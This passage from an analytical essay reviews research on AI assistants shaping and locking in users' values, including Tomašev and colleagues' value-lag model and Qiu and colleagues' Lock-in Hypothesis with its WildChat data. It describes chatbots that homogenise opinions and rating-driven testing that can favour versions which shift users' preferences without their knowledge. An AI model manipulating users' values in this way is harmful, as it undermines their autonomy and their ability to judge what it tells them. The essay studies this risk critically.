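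The model's main assumption is that each environment has a best set of values, so moving towards E always counts as doing better. An assistant that delays people must therefore be bad for them. But if a government begins to persecute a minority, the values that would serve most citizens best may include looking away. An assistant that kept citizens attached to their old values would then do some good, like the imagined machine that upheld the Weimar constitution. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights.

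Another assumption makes their central theorem less surprising than it sounds. They prove that in steadily changing surroundings, any increase in α makes the user worse off. But the assistant in this model can influence its user only by pulling her towards an outdated picture of herself. It can't help her learn faster by telling her something true about home care, although Costello's system apparently helped people with false beliefs in this way. If the model allowed this, some kinds of influence could reduce her lag.

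Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they expect people to trust and follow an assistant that closely matches their values. This psychological claim may be true, but it is an assumption of the model. An assistant could faithfully follow the daughter's present wishes when booking her flights and have almost no effect on what she wants from life. The theorem is a reason to limit an assistant's influence on values, but it doesn't show that assistants should ignore what their users value.

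The remedies that Tomašev and colleagues suggest also depend on E, the best values for the user's circumstances. An assistant could reduce its influence and learn faster whenever its user was far from E. This works well in their simulations, and best when the assistant does both. A real assistant can't measure the distance, because nobody can tell it where E is for the daughter. They accept that it would have to use indirect signs, but a developer who chose those signs would be deciding which way her values ought to go.

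All these results come from derivations and simulations, and nobody has measured α or w in real people. The simulated population consists of the same people throughout, so the model leaves out generational replacement. The model is most useful for showing what to look for, such as a user whose life is getting worse even though her assistant understands her perfectly.

### Feedback across a whole population

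Value lock-in becomes more serious if it affects many people together. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which language models learn from what people write, influence what people believe, and then learn from the people they have influenced. In its mathematical model, a group of users tries to estimate an unknown quantity. In the congregation, this could be how many falls a paid carer prevents. Each member has her own experience to draw on. The AI system combines all the members' beliefs and reports the result. Each member treats the report as independent evidence, although it includes her own opinion. She becomes more confident, the system learns from her greater confidence, and the next report sounds even more certain.

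Let s be how much the system trusts each user and t how much each user trusts the system, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that with n users, the group settles on a false belief if n × s × t is greater than 1. With 100 users, this happens if s and t are both slightly above 0.1.

This condition is harder to meet than it looks. If the system gives each of its 100 users a weight of 0.01, as in an average, n × s is 1, and the danger arises only if users trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The proof also concerns a question with a correct answer, so it applies better to the number of falls than to whether a daughter should stay.

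They then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played ordinary people with opinions on four topics from an internet debating forum. Another copy played an authority, which read everyone's opinion and announced a summary. The simulated people changed their views according to how much they were told to trust the authority. On all four topics, their opinions became much more alike and ended near one extreme. The simulation shows one way lock-in could happen, but its agents never encountered new evidence between announcements, and real people may not behave as a language model does when it plays them.

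Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose on the main measure among users of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six versions of the analysis linked updates to less variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

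Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at certain tasks and so attract more requests of the same kind. The variety of concepts in people's messages is also different from the variety of values they hold. Two people who write to a chatbot about abortion use the same concept even if they disagree about it, and someone who stops asking about religion may be as devout as before.

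The model by Tomašev and colleagues suggests another way communities could become more alike. Suppose two congregations live in different conditions, so the best values for one are at +1 on some scale and the best for the other are at −1. They never meet, but their members use assistants that the developer has also trained towards a constitution, a fixed set of values at 0. If this training affects the assistants' pictures of their users as strongly as the users do, the congregations end up at +0.5 and −0.5 (with α and λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05). A neutral constitution can therefore halve the difference between two communities even if neither is persuaded that it was wrong.

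Institutions can add to the delay if they follow public opinion. When they adjust to people's values as fast as people learn from experience, E moves at half its original speed even if assistants have no influence, because people and their institutions wait for each other. At the standard learning rate, an influence of 0.1 reduces the speed to a third of the original, and an influence of 0.5 reduces it to a seventh. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

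### Parents, schools and the media

People shaped one another's values long before AI. Carroll and colleagues mention advertising, political campaigns, therapy and education, which already make use of people's openness to influence. Upbringing involves the same circularity as the chatbot. One woman may be glad that her parents taught her loyalty, and another may be glad that hers taught her to obey every man, so neither woman's gratitude proves that her parents were right.

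Parents cannot avoid influencing their children, so people judge an upbringing partly by how the parents influenced the child. They ask whether the parents lied, whether the child met people who lived differently, and whether she could disagree without losing her home. The same questions can help to assess a chatbot. If the congregation's members never learned that the chatbot's replies favoured personal choice, or seldom heard the case for staying, their approval counts for less.

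Unlike small children, who have few settled values for their parents to override, Bob already had a view about conspiracy theories. A chatbot for adults is therefore more like a therapist than a parent. A therapist may change what clients want, but should do so only with their agreement.

A company can also test its methods of influence on a much larger scale than parents can. It can try many versions of a chatbot and keep the one that users rate most highly. If changing users' preferences raises the ratings, this process can favor versions that do this, even if nobody at the company intended to manipulate anyone. Advertisers and websites raise the same problem because they also test what works, but a chatbot can adapt its argument to each person during a private conversation.

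The influences on a child also compete with one another. A teacher may contradict her parents, and a friend may contradict the teacher. If one AI system helps with her homework, summarises the news and advises her about her family, she will hear fewer competing views. Readers of a partisan newspaper usually know which side it is on, but most of Jakesch's participants didn't notice their assistant's slant.

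Research on online media gives reason for caution in predicting how an AI system will influence people's values. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which recommendation systems created echo chambers, where people mostly encounter views they already hold, but also studies with opposing findings. Reviews of this research have been inconclusive.

The company could learn more about its influence by running a randomised experiment of the kind Qiu and colleagues recommend to AI developers. With users' consent, it could give some of them answer B and others a reply that began with the parents' needs, and ask both groups about family duty before the experiment and a few years later. If the groups' views had diverged, the chatbot would be at least partly responsible. The experiment wouldn't show which group's views had changed for the better. To judge that, the company would have to listen to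 people's reasons. If a woman in the congregation can explain why she no longer shares her mother's view, and has heard the best case for it, her approval is worth something even if a chatbot first made her think about the question.
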